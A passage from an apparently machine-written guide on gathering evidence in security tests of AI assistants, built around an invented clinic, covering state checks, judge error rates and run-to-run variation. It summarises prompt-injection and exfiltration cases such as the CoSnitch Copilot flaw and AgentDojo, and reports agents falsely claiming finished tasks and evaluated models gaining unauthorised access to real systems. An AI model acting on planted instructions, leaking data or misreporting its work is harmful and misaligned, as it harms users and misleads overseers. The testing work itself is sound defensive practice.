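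Ordinary medical data offers no such protection. There are only 31 potassium values with one decimal place from 3.0 to 6.0 mmol/L, so a model that picked one at random would match a given patient's result about once in 31 attempts. Pritchard is not a rare surname either. If the clinic had found a real Mr Pritchard with a potassium of 5.9, it would have had good reason to worry, but it would still have needed the query log.

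When a canary turns up in another patient's session, the query may have fetched the wrong record, or a cache may have mixed up two sessions. The canary alone doesn't show which happened, so the clinic needs its logs to know what to repair.

A missing canary is much less informative. The model may have received the record and summarised it without the reference number, an output filter may have removed the string, or the fault may have affected only records without canaries. Suppose the clinic has 20,000 patient records, ten of them with canaries, and its query occasionally fetches one other record at random. Each error has a 1 in 2,000 chance of fetching a record with a canary. After 1,000 errors, the chance that at least one has done so is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰), so the clinic would probably have seen no canaries in the wrong place.

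A tester can also change an ordinary fact and see whether the answer changes. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used this method to measure how often an answer comes from the document it cites. The researchers replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the model the question again. If the answer kept the original fact, the model had supplied it from its training. Across five sizes of one model family and a second family for comparison, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims that could carry a citation came from the model's memory. The clinic could try this by changing a made-up patient's potassium from 4.1 to 4.7. An answer of 4.7 would suggest that the model used the record, but the value is easy to guess, so the tester would need to repeat the test several times with different numbers.

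### Why the model's own account proves nothing

Asking the assistant where it found Mr Pritchard's result would be quicker, but its answer could be invented, because the model produces it by the same token-by-token process that produced the potassium result. If it replied that the figure came from a laboratory letter of 3 March, both the letter and the patient could be invented.

Citations have the same weakness. Abbas and colleagues tested the standard check, in which a second model judges whether the cited passage supports the claim. Even when restricted to the cited passage, the second model did no better than chance at detecting claims that came from memory. They attribute this to the fact that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. The passage therefore supports the claim and the check succeeds, but this doesn't show that the model used the passage.

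Some evidence suggests that a model's account of where its answer came from is not pure guesswork. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered a question about a document. The researchers then altered some of the numbers the model had stored while processing the text, and asked it for its source. They wanted to know whether the model bases its reply on rereading the document, on its general knowledge or on something left over from producing the answer. Changing the stored numbers could change which source supplied an answer, even against the instructions, so those numbers have some connection with the source. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear classifier could tell from a model's internal states whether an answer came from the supplied text or from training.

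Testers can rarely use any of this, because customers of a commercial model usually see its text but not its internal numbers. Abbas and colleagues found that even when the probabilities were available, the best of ten attribution methods was too inaccurate to act on, because it measured what the model had learned rather than which information it had used.

A model's output becomes a less reliable guide to where it came from as conversations grow more complicated. In two experiments with six models, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish their own text from text that came from outside. When they had little to remember, the models recognised their own text almost perfectly. After a delay within the conversation, they did better on outside text than on their own, though not dependably. A model that confuses the two may present something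 it made up as something the user told it.

*When AI memory, simulation and provenance collide* (Arjun, 2026), published on the trade site SecurityBrief UK, describes an August 2026 test of AI Fiesta, an application that shows answers from several models side by side. Arjun, a security engineer, used his own paid account to test whether a user could still tell where a security-sensitive answer came from when system instructions, saved memories and tool-like features all fed into the same conversation.

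He began with a prompt worded like an audit. Some models refused, while one returned what looked like internal operating rules, including a rule against revealing them. Arjun did not take this as proof that he had obtained the real system prompt, because a model can invent one. (Whether a genuine leaked prompt would count as a vulnerability depends on the vendor's rules.)

Next he asked about files with generic names that suggested sensitive contents, as if the models could search a document store. Several answered correctly that they had no access to files. Another called its result hypothetical, then produced a very convincing simulated tool result with file paths, database credentials and a "200 OK" status, the code a web server returns when a request succeeds.

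Then an answer labelled as Gemini's included accurate details about Arjun's engineering background and his earlier work with a research team at the security company Zscaler. These details came from his account's saved memory, and he could verify them himself. Next to these facts, a made-up Zscaler server name no longer seemed to him like a random placeholder. The models then built on their own earlier outputs, producing a fuller and more consistent account with incident records, private network addresses and logs of failed connections. Arjun had never supplied or possessed any such details.

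When he asked whether the items were real, one model labelled several of them "REAL" and attributed them to named files. Another described the same kinds of values as synthetic. When he asked the first model for the complete contents of its files, it replied that the values were simulated and the files did not exist in its context.

That retraction deserves no more trust than the claim it replaced, because both were text from the same model and the retraction may have been a response to Arjun's evident doubt. The evidence that the data was invented is that nothing he had entered contained it and the models disagreed about it. Arjun rightly did not try the credentials or connect to the servers, and he had no retrieval logs, so he could not establish whether Zscaler had been compromised. By the time he prepared his account, he had not received a substantive reply from a person at AI Fiesta.

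Security teams increasingly use such assistants to investigate alerts, and Arjun thinks invented details could mislead them. If two models report the same server name, an analyst may think that two sources agree when the second model has only repeated or extended the first one's invention. The analyst might then needlessly replace working passwords. After seeing many such inventions, an analyst might also dismiss a real leak. Arjun wants the application to attach a source identifier, the time of retrieval, the user's authorisation and a record of the tool call to everything it retrieves, in a form the model cannot write. The clinic could do this for laboratory results with a modest amount of code.

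### CoSnitch: testing what Copilot described

A model's account of its own system can still be a useful lead. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Personal, the consumer version of the assistant, that the security company's researchers found by questioning Copilot about itself. When they asked how a prompt could run without any action by the user, Copilot answered that this was not possible. They kept asking why, in natural follow-up questions, and learned more about how the system worked from the technical reasons in each answer. Eventually, in one of these refusals, Copilot named an undocumented URL parameter (an extra setting at the end of a web address), described its former function, and listed the protections that had supposedly disabled it.

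At that point, the researchers had only a suspicious output. Copilot might have invented the parameter, or it might have been a real feature that no longer worked. They built a link as Copilot had described, using a known parameter to fill in the prompt box and the undocumented one, `autorun`, which was supposed to submit the prompt. When they opened the link, the prompt ran without a further click. Copilot had been right that the parameter existed but wrong that the protections worked, and they could not have told from its wording which claim was true.

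A prompt in such a link had access to everything the victim had connected to Copilot. In tests, Varonis had Copilot search a connected Gmail account, put what it found in a web address and fetch that address, which sent the data to a server the researchers had chosen. One of the emails it retrieved contained a password in plain text. A separate weakness let a web page write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page.

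Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and the fix came out on 18 August 2026. That day, Microsoft also published an advisory for an information disclosure vulnerability in Copilot on the web, listed in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-24301 and rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The advisory credits Lior Adar of Varonis and two other people, and it records no known exploitation. It does not use the name CoSnitch, but TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* and Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, an alert from the country's computer emergency team, both link that name to the CVE number.

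Varonis does not explain how the parameter's name got into Copilot's answer. The name may have been in the training data or in documentation that Copilot could reach. Copilot may also have guessed it, because `autorun` is an obvious name for such a setting and much easier to guess than 32 random characters. The security finding does not depend on the source of the name, since the link worked regardless. For the potassium result, however, the main question is where the output came from.

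### Mr Pritchard's potassium result

The invented clinic can answer that question because it owns the database, the application and the logs. It starts with the trace, the recorded sequence of prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and responses in one run. The login record confirms that the session carried the right patient's identifier. The query returned four passages, and the original records show that all four belong to her. Neither "Pritchard" nor "5.9" appears in the prompt the model received. The query therefore did not break Rule 1 on this run.

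The trace also rules out several other explanations. The patient's earlier chats were not part of the prompt, and they do not mention a Pritchard. The assistant called no tool, and its only tool sends messages, so it could not have looked anything up. The clinic's own software does not store finished answers, so it could not have sent this patient someone else's.

The clinic then searches its data for Pritchard. It has no patient with that name under any likely spelling, including among former patients and deleted accounts, and no potassium result of 5.9 in anyone's record. This is stronger evidence than the trace of a single run, because a record that was never in the clinic's database cannot have leaked from it.

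Finally, the tester plants canaries in the records of thirty made-up patients and confirms that each patient's account can retrieve its own canary. The tester then asks 400 questions from other accounts, including the original question about the blood test, and no canary appears. For the reasons above, this result adds only a little evidence, and the clinic would not have relied on it alone.

The clinic cannot inspect its model supplier's servers, so it cannot rule out that the result came from another customer's data about a different Mr Pritchard. It can send the supplier the request's identifier and ask. The model might also have partly reproduced a case from a medical textbook, which the clinic cannot check because a surname and a number are too little to search for. But nothing supports either possibility, and neither would involve the clinic's records. The clinic therefore concludes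 that the model invented the result. The patient's own laboratory report gave no potassium value because the laboratory had rejected the sample, and the model seems to have filled in the missing value.

The result is still a defect, and could be dangerous. A potassium of 5.9 mmol/L is above the normal range, and high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. A patient who thought the figure was hers might stop taking a medicine she needs. An invented normal value could be worse, because she would not know to repeat the test. Someone from the clinic should ring her. The developers should have the application copy laboratory values directly from the database into the answer, and have the model write only the explanation. Telling the model not to mention other patients might well remove Mr Pritchard's name but leave the 5.9, and the name was the only thing that made the patient suspicious.

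## Proving that a control let something through

In the hypothetical clinic, the model made up the potassium result, so the tool call for a message to an outside address is what remains to investigate. The call shows only what the model requested. To find out whether the message function let the request through, the tester can look for four kinds of evidence, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | In the invented clinic | What it leaves open |
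|---|---|---|
| The model's claim that it acted | The assistant writes "I've sent your results to the new address" | Whether the model requested anything at all |
| A tool call in the trace | The trace contains a call to the message function with an outside address | Whether the function sent the message or refused |
| An allow decision at the enforcement point | The function's log has "allowed" against that call | Whether the message went out, and to whom |
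| The effect itself | The message arrives in an outside mailbox that the tester owns | What caused it, and whether a rule forbids it |

### From the model's claim to the effect

Models often claim to have done things they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by customer-service agents. In each run, a program had compared the final state of the system with the required state and found a mismatch. The agent still claimed success in its closing message in 616 of them. In a typical case, the agent told an airline customer that a $686 refund had gone to her card when the database had no record of it. The share of failed runs with a false claim of success ranged from 3 per cent in telecoms tasks to 47 per cent in retail.

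False claims may even be more common when a control has worked. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent when researchers withdrew a tool that an agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. A model is in a roughly similar position when a message function rejects its call, so it could well say "I've sent it" anyway.

A claim can also be partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that finished its changes and passed 225 tests, but sent the code to the wrong place and reported "Done". Something may have happened even if the agent didn't report it. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), only 52.0 per cent of the checked facts about a task could be recovered from the agents' reports, although the agents supplied 93.6 per cent when asked directly.

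A tool call is better evidence, but only if the application's code recorded it. In raesene's security test in *Report Card*, one model wrote tool calls as ordinary text, in its own notation, and never invoked a tool. Searching that transcript for the tool's name would have turned up calls that never happened.

The allow decision comes from the code that the tester is checking. If the clinic's message function checks one address and sends to another, its log will still contain an ordinary "allowed". If the mail server is down, a message that the function approved will never leave. Under a literal reading of the clinic's statement for Rule 2, that run would count as a pass, so it is worth confirming that the mail server is working before the test.

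Evidence of the effect has to come from outside the model. *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities*, by the automated security testing company XBOW, gives examples such as a server making an outbound request or a tester obtaining data that should be out of reach. XBOW's AI agent once flagged an open-source mail-synchronisation server as possibly vulnerable to SQL injection because its responses resembled those of known cases. Separate code then sent requests designed to cause a delay if the server was vulnerable, and compared the response times with those for harmless requests. XBOW reported the flaw only after the delays proved consistent.

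What counts as the effect depends on the rule. Sending a message leaves a copy in a mailbox, but reading a record changes nothing in the database. For Rule 1, the database's log of what the query returned is therefore the closest the clinic can get to the effect. A canary is a useful second source.

### Attempted and completed actions

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much attempts and effects can differ. In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) gave six small open models the same fifteen tasks, three times each. The models worked as agents inside a cluster with no internet access. Some of the reports they read contained hidden instructions, and a tool server refused any email to an address outside the fictional company.

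| Model | Hidden instructions acted on | Attempts to email outside | Unrequested internal emails | Delivered outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-1B | 6 of 12 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 of 12 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 3 of 12 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 6 of 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 1 of 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 1 of 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Mikhalev correctly concludes that the models' scores changed with the model while the boundary's score stayed the same, but the six zeros in the last column are not equally informative. Only two models ever made requests for the tool server to send anything outside, 23 in total. The server had nothing to refuse from the other four, so their zeros provide little evidence about it.

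Granite-4.0-1B made no outside attempts because the software running it restricted the addresses it could write in a tool call to those inside the company. When Mikhalev hid that restriction in another run, the same model tried to email outside 37 times, and the tool server refused every time. Those refusals are much better evidence that the server's check works than the zero in the table. Qwen3.5-2B made its 18 attempts because its users had asked it to send the emails, not because of hidden instructions. It retried after each refusal, so the attempts represent fewer than 18 separate situations.

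Granite-4.0-1B sent 17 internal emails to colleagues whom nobody had named. The rule "Nothing leaves the company" held throughout, but these emails would have broken a rule that emails go only to people the user chose. The clinic's Rule 2 is closer to this stricter rule, because it forbids sending to another patient's address as well as to a stranger's. The experiment is one engineer's work on his own system, with models far smaller than most businesses would use.

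Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, put a customer's note into the error messages that an AI agent read to sort failures from a web-testing tool. One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs. The controls around it held, but a tester who scored only the model would have reported a serious security failure.

Sometimes a model's refusals leave too few attempts to test the controls. A conference talk listed by DevConf.US (2026) describes a test that avoided this by using an "abliterated" model, one whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The test ran 91 hostile prompts against three levels of protection. At the unprotected level, the probes succeeded 40 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on their type (Red Hat, 2026). So a large share of the attacks failed even with no protection and a model altered not to refuse. A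 success rate of, say, 30 per cent at a protected level should be compared with those figures, not with 100 per cent.

OX Security's *AI Security Testing* recommends failing a test whenever the prompt leads the model to call a privileged function, even if the function refuses, because the system attempted something unsafe. This makes some sense, since a model that often makes such calls will cause harm as soon as it reaches a function without a check. But if the clinic followed this advice, a working message function and a broken one would both produce a failed test, and the engineers could not tell from the result which they had.

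### State checks

A *state check* examines what changed in the system and ignores what the model said. For Rule 2, the tester copies the list of sent messages (*M₀*) and the patient's addresses on file (*A*) before the run, then copies the list of sent messages again afterwards (*M₁*). The control has failed if any message in *M₁* but not in *M₀* has a recipient outside *A*. Ordinary code can check this, and the result doesn't depend on how the assistant describes what it did.

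Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a widely used test environment on this principle. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives

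(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases.

The attacks use indirect prompt injection, for example through an email. After the run, a function written for that injection task checks the state of the simulated system and returns true only if the attack reached its goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use another model for scoring, because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

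The method counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's whole goal. One travel task requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris *and* email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did only one of these, and the task's success rate was 0 per cent. *AgentArmor* (2025) criticises the same rule using an attack that aims to copy every unread email. If one email is missing, AgentDojo records a failed attack. That is acceptable for a researcher comparing attacks, but a clinic needs to detect the theft of 49 letters out of 50. Its state check should look for the event that the control statement forbids, regardless of how much of the attacker's plan succeeded.

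A negative result also needs a baseline. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can run an injection task by itself, as though the user had asked for it. If the agent cannot complete the task in that setting, the attack's failure is not evidence that the defence worked. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suspected that weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's instructions correctly.

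Some outcomes can't be checked by comparing lists, such as whether an email reveals a negotiating position. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) limits the model judge's role in these cases. Code first extracts the relevant text, such as the body of the emails to one recipient. The model then answers one yes-or-no question about that text three times, and the majority answer is used. All other checks are true-or-false tests on tool calls and sent emails.

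That scoring counts a crashed check as false, so a bug in the test can be recorded as a failed attack. *ASPI* (2026) likewise counts incomplete or ambiguous evidence as no success. Both choices keep researchers from exaggerating an attack's success, but they would be wrong for the clinic, whose verdict rule treats such runs as inconclusive.

### How often judges are wrong

Many test suites search the answer for suspicious words or give it to a judge, and never check the system's state. A word search is easy to fool. OX Security's sample code, which the company presents as a bare starting point, flags any answer that contains "secret", "password" or "api key". It would flag "I can't share passwords" but miss a leaked key printed on its own.

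Judges are more flexible, but they can be badly wrong. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five jailbreak methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. One judge screened the outputs. People then rated those it had flagged from 1 to 5, with 3 or above counting as harmful. By the paper's counts, they found 1,437 of 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, or about 22 per cent. (The percentages beside those counts seem to be the wrong way round.)

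The researchers next gave 2,746 of these outputs, half harmful and half harmless, to four other judges. On average, the judges did little better than random guessing. The researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. On one model's outputs, a judge called JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

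These figures probably make judges look worse than they would on everyday material. The first judge had wrongly flagged every harmless output in the sample, so the sample was full of misleading cases. Nobody rated the outputs that the first judge had passed, so the study cannot show how many harmful outputs that judge missed. The study also concerns harmful content, not access to data.

Advani tested whether judges could tell if an agent had done what it claimed, which is closer to the clinic's question. Five judges read records of the customer-service runs under five sets of instructions, and Advani used the result of the state check as the correct answer. No combination of judge and instructions had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge also received the full task specification. Judges were more likely to answer "completed" when the agent ended with confident language, whether or not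 it had done anything. A judge that reads the agent's claim relies partly on the weakest evidence in the table at the start of this section.

*VPI-Bench* (2025), by contrast, found judges highly accurate. On 100 hand-labelled records of agents under attack, a majority vote of judges matched the human labels 98 per cent of the time on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and 95 per cent on whether it had completed it. The judges may have had clearer cases to decide. Accuracy can also mislead when the event is rare. If an attack succeeds in 5 runs out of 100, a judge that always answers "no" is right 95 per cent of the time.

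### A judge looking for rare failures

Suppose the invented clinic's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are real failures. A judge catches 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless answers:

10 × 0.90 = 9 real failures flagged

990 × 0.05 = 49.5 harmless answers flagged

The judge raises about 58 alarms, and 9 are real, roughly 15 per cent. One real failure goes unnoticed. The harmless answers outnumber the failures 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. In general, if a share *p* of the answers are failures, the judge catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

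*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

*SARSteer* (2025) compares a real judge's labels with human labels on 500 outputs. They agreed on 90.8 per cent. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so *s* is about 98 per cent and *f* about 14 per cent. Of its 226 alarms, 183 (81 per cent) were real. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 were unsafe, the same judge would raise about 145 alarms, and only about 10 of them (7 per cent) would be real.

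Published error rates need careful reading because authors divide by different totals. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives its judge a false positive rate of 3.7 per cent and a false negative rate of 9.6 per cent, but these are 10 and 26 responses as shares of all 270. The other figures in the same table imply that about 195 responses were truly unsafe and 75 were safe. The judge therefore missed about 13 per cent of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13 per cent of the safe ones. Using 3.7 per cent instead of 13 per cent in the formula above would give less than a third as many false alarms.

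A judge with these weaknesses can still save work, because reading 58 answers takes far less time than reading 1,000. The clinic can then use the logs to check whether each alarm is a real leak. It should not report 58 alarms as 58 leaks, or the absence of alarms as proof that the query works. The database cannot show whether an answer breaks the rule "do not offer diagnoses", but the clinic could use a judge for that rule once its clinicians had measured both of the judge's error rates on the assistant's own answers.

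### Isolating the test environment

Before running an attack, the clinic has to make sure that it can reach only the clinic's own systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which the company's models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed. One of the company's lessons is to check every internet access path before testing begins. The clinic can do this by trying to connect from the test environment to an outside address and confirming that the connection fails. Its test mail server should deliver only to mailboxes the tester controls.

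### The evidence record for one run

The tester first returns to the original tool call. The function's log marks the call "refused", and the mail server sent nothing, so Rule 2 held and the call was only a suspicious output.

On a later run with the same planted letter, a message arrives in the tester's outside mailbox. The tester keeps the following record so that another person can check the finding independently.

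| Item | In the invented clinic's run |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs | The system prompt, the patient's question ("What does the hospital letter mean?") and the full text of the planted letter, saved as files |
| Versions | The model's full version name and the application's release number |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7 (a setting for how much chance enters the choice of tokens) and the tool definitions |
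| Identity and permissions | A made-up patient with an ordinary account and one address on file, copied before the run |
| Retrieved documents | The planted letter and two appointment notes, all from this patient's record |
| Tool call | One call to the message function, with two recipients: the address on file, then the outside address |
| Decision and effect | "Allowed" in the function's log; two deliveries in the mail server's log; the message itself in the outside mailbox |
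| Timestamps | Call and decision at 14:02:07, deliveries at 14:02:09, arrival at 14:02:12, from synchronised clocks |
| Comparison run | The same question, versions and settings, with the planted instruction removed from the letter; no tool call |
| Redaction | No real patient's data in the run; the tester removed a staff member's name from the copy for the developers |

A screenshot of the conversation would have contained almost none of this. The version name matters because a supplier can replace a model without changing the product's name. The copy of the patient's addresses shows that nobody added the outside address during the run. The timestamps and the run identifier in every log tie the delivery to this call rather than another message sent that afternoon. The comparison run is the evidence that the planted instruction caused the call, but a single uneventful run is weak evidence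 when the model's answers vary.

If a run exposes a real patient's data, the tester should replace it with consistent labels, such as "Patient A", in every copy that leaves the team. The unredacted original should be stored where only a few people can open it. A plain hash doesn't hide medical values well, because a potassium test has only 31 likely results, and anyone could hash them all and see which one matches.

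Rule 2 has failed, possibly because the function checks only the first recipient. It refused the call in which the outside address was the only recipient, but allowed the call in which the patient's own address came first. To confirm this explanation, the tester needs more calls with two recipients, and the model may not write one the next time it reads the letter.

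## Reproducing a failure when the model's answers vary

In the invented clinic, the tester has one run in which a message reached an outside mailbox, and suspects that the message function checks only the first recipient. The tester repeats the run three times with the same letter and the same question, and each time the assistant summarises the letter and sends nothing. If the letter triggers a message in about a third of runs, three runs in a row without one are not unusual, but a developer who saw only those three might conclude that the fault had gone away.

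### Why identical-looking runs differ

The most familiar cause is the element of chance in picking each token. The model gives every possible next token a score, *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature, *T*:

probability of token *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ the sum of e^(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*

Suppose the software is choosing between only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks the lower-scoring token 27 per cent of the time. At the clinic's setting of 0.7, this falls to 19 per cent, and at 0.2 to less than 1 per cent. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. A single pick of the lower-scoring token can determine whether the model writes a tool call.

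Even at temperature zero, which should make answers repeatable, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab examined why in a post excerpted in jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

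Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in a model's answers to the load on the server. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which changes with traffic, affects how the software groups its additions. The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, but one changed token can alter everything after it. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Willison (2025) quotes the company's reply that a model's calculation usually contains no step that depends on this order. The company published code to remove the batch-size effect, which helps people who run their own servers, but customers of a hosted model have to accept the variation.

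The supplier may also have changed the model. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63 and 16.11 per cent of attempts, so a report that gave only the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" would have omitted a more than threefold difference.

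An open model's answers vary with quantisation, the storage of its numbers at lower precision to save memory. One 2-bit copy of CodeLlama leaked the key in 69.52 per cent of attempts, while a 4-bit copy from the same source leaked it in 15.49 per cent and a 4-bit copy from another source in 58.16 per cent. Lower precision did not always increase leakage, since one 2-bit copy of Llama 2 leaked the least in its set. These models are old and the rates are not a reliable guide today, but the differences are large enough that an attack that works on one copy could fail to reproduce on another.

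Other changes come from the application. Suppose the clinic's query returns at most four passages. If the made-up patient acquires a few more notes that mention the hospital, the planted letter may drop to fifth place, and the model will never receive the instruction. Earlier turns of a conversation also affect the answer, because the application usually sends them to the model again with each new question. A model that has just declined to write to an outside address may keep declining. In a very long conversation, the application may cut the oldest text, possibly including the letter, to fit the model's limit.

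### What to hold fixed and what to write down

| What varies | How a tester can hold it fixed | What to record in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | Temperature zero, or a fixed seed for the random numbers if the supplier offers one | All settings, and every answer, including the dull ones |
| Arithmetic on shared servers | Run the model on one's own hardware, with code that removes the batch effect | The time of each request |
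| Model version | Ask for a dated version instead of a general name | The version the supplier reports, and the date |
| Retrieved passages | Restore the same copy of the database before each run | The passages in full, in the order the model received them |
| Conversation and memory | Use a new session and a fresh made-up patient for each run | The complete prompt |

With a hosted model, the clinic can hold the items in the last two rows completely constant, but the others only partly. Even when it uses a dated version name, it has to trust the supplier that nothing behind that name has changed.

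Researchers often leave out these details. Evertz and fourteen colleagues checked all 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024, looking for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one. Four of the nine concern training: poisoned data, overlap between training and test data, training on text that models wrote, and irrelevant cues that a model learns by accident. The other five could catch the clinic's tester as well:

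- trusting a judge's labels without checking them
- cutting off input that is too long for the model
- relying on one fixed or vague prompt
- drawing conclusions about one model from tests of another
- failing to identify the model precisely

The last was the most common. It ran through 53 of the 72 papers, and none of them discussed it.

A judge is also a model, and its scores can change between versions. When Evertz and colleagues used different versions of GPT-4 to find hateful tweets, one caught 82 per cent of them and another 41 per cent. If a team rescored its old runs after updating the judge, its measured failure rate could halve even though the application had not changed.

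*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a fuller example of record-keeping. Its testing platform, PromptSecurity, saves each experiment's prompts, responses, judge decisions, component configurations, generation settings and dataset identifiers, along with the number of queries, calls to helper models, running time and timestamps. *SoK* treats two results as directly comparable only if all the components and relevant settings match. According to *SoK*, a team can exactly replay a model it runs itself by using a fixed seed on unchanged hardware and software, but a result from a hosted model is a measurement at a particular time. PromptSecurity tests single exchanges with a model, so the clinic would also have to record retrieved passages, tool calls and the decisions of its message function.

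Fixing every setting helps an engineer trace a fault, but a tester who wants to measure how often the fault occurs needs the settings of the live service. The clinic's assistant runs at temperature 0.7 when patients use it. At temperature zero, it might follow the planted instruction in nearly every run or in almost none, and neither result would describe the assistant that patients use.

### Separating the model's attempts from the control's decisions

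The clinic's tester now plans 80 runs, restoring the database and starting a new session before each one. Half use the letter with the planted instruction and half use the same letter without it. The tester alternates between the two so that if the supplier changes the model halfway through, the change affects both sets about equally. The original failed run does not count.

With the instruction, a message reaches the outside mailbox in 12 of 40 runs. In five others, the model writes a call with the outside address as the only recipient, and the message function rejects it. The model writes no call in the remaining 23 runs. Without the instruction, no message goes outside in 40 runs. If the instruction made no difference, the chance that all 12 messages would occur in the runs with the instruction would be about 1 in 11,000.

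So the letter causes the failure in 30 per cent of runs. It would be easy to read this as a measure of how badly the control works, but the figure combines two things:

**chance of a breach = chance that the model attempts the forbidden action × chance that the control lets the attempt through**

The 40 runs don't measure the second factor well. The model attempted to write to an outside address 17 times and the function let 12 attempts through, or 71 per cent, which makes the function's check look erratic. The tester can measure it more reliably by leaving the model out. A short program takes the tool call from the trace of the failed run and sends it to the message function, in a session belonging to the same made-up patient. It then tries two variations.

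| Recipients, in order | Calls sent | Messages that reached the outside mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's address, outside address | 20 | 20 |
| Outside address, patient's address | 20 | 0 |
| Outside address only | 20 | 0 |

The function always checks the first recipient and never checks any others. The formula works if the tester applies it to each kind of call separately. For calls with the patient's address first, it gives 12/40 × 20/20, or 30 per cent, and for calls to the outside address alone, it gives 5/40 × 0/20, or zero.

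The 30 per cent therefore measures how often the model, given this letter and these settings, writes the kind of call that the function fails to stop. If the supplier replaced the model with one that wrote such calls in 1 per cent of runs, the breach rate would fall to 1 per cent, but the function would still fail to stop those calls. A more persuasive letter would raise the rate again.

If the function's code involves no randomness, one call of each kind would be enough. The other nineteen calls of each kind check that the outcome doesn't depend on timing. The program must also enter the application at the same point as a real tool call. If it entered after the check, every message would go out because of a fault in the test.

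The second factor is harder to measure if the control is also a model, such as a judge that approves tool calls. The judge may let through a different proportion of calls on different days, and wording that persuades the first model may also persuade the judge. The tester would need to measure the judge on calls that real attacks produced, since calls written for the test may be easier to catch.

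OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends working on both factors. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker whom some callers will inevitably deceive, so the employer limits the refunds any one worker can give. It also describes an attack that outside researchers reported, an email disguised as routine follow-up from a colleague, which "worked 50% of the time" in testing with one user request. This is a measured rate, unrelated to the 50 per cent that OpenAI requires of some bug reports. Like the clinic's 30 per cent, it applies only to one email, one request and one version of a product.

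### How precise the 30 per cent is

Forty runs give only a rough estimate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* runs, its ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *p̂* = 0.30 and *n* = 40, this gives

(0.348 ± 0.150) ÷ 1.096,

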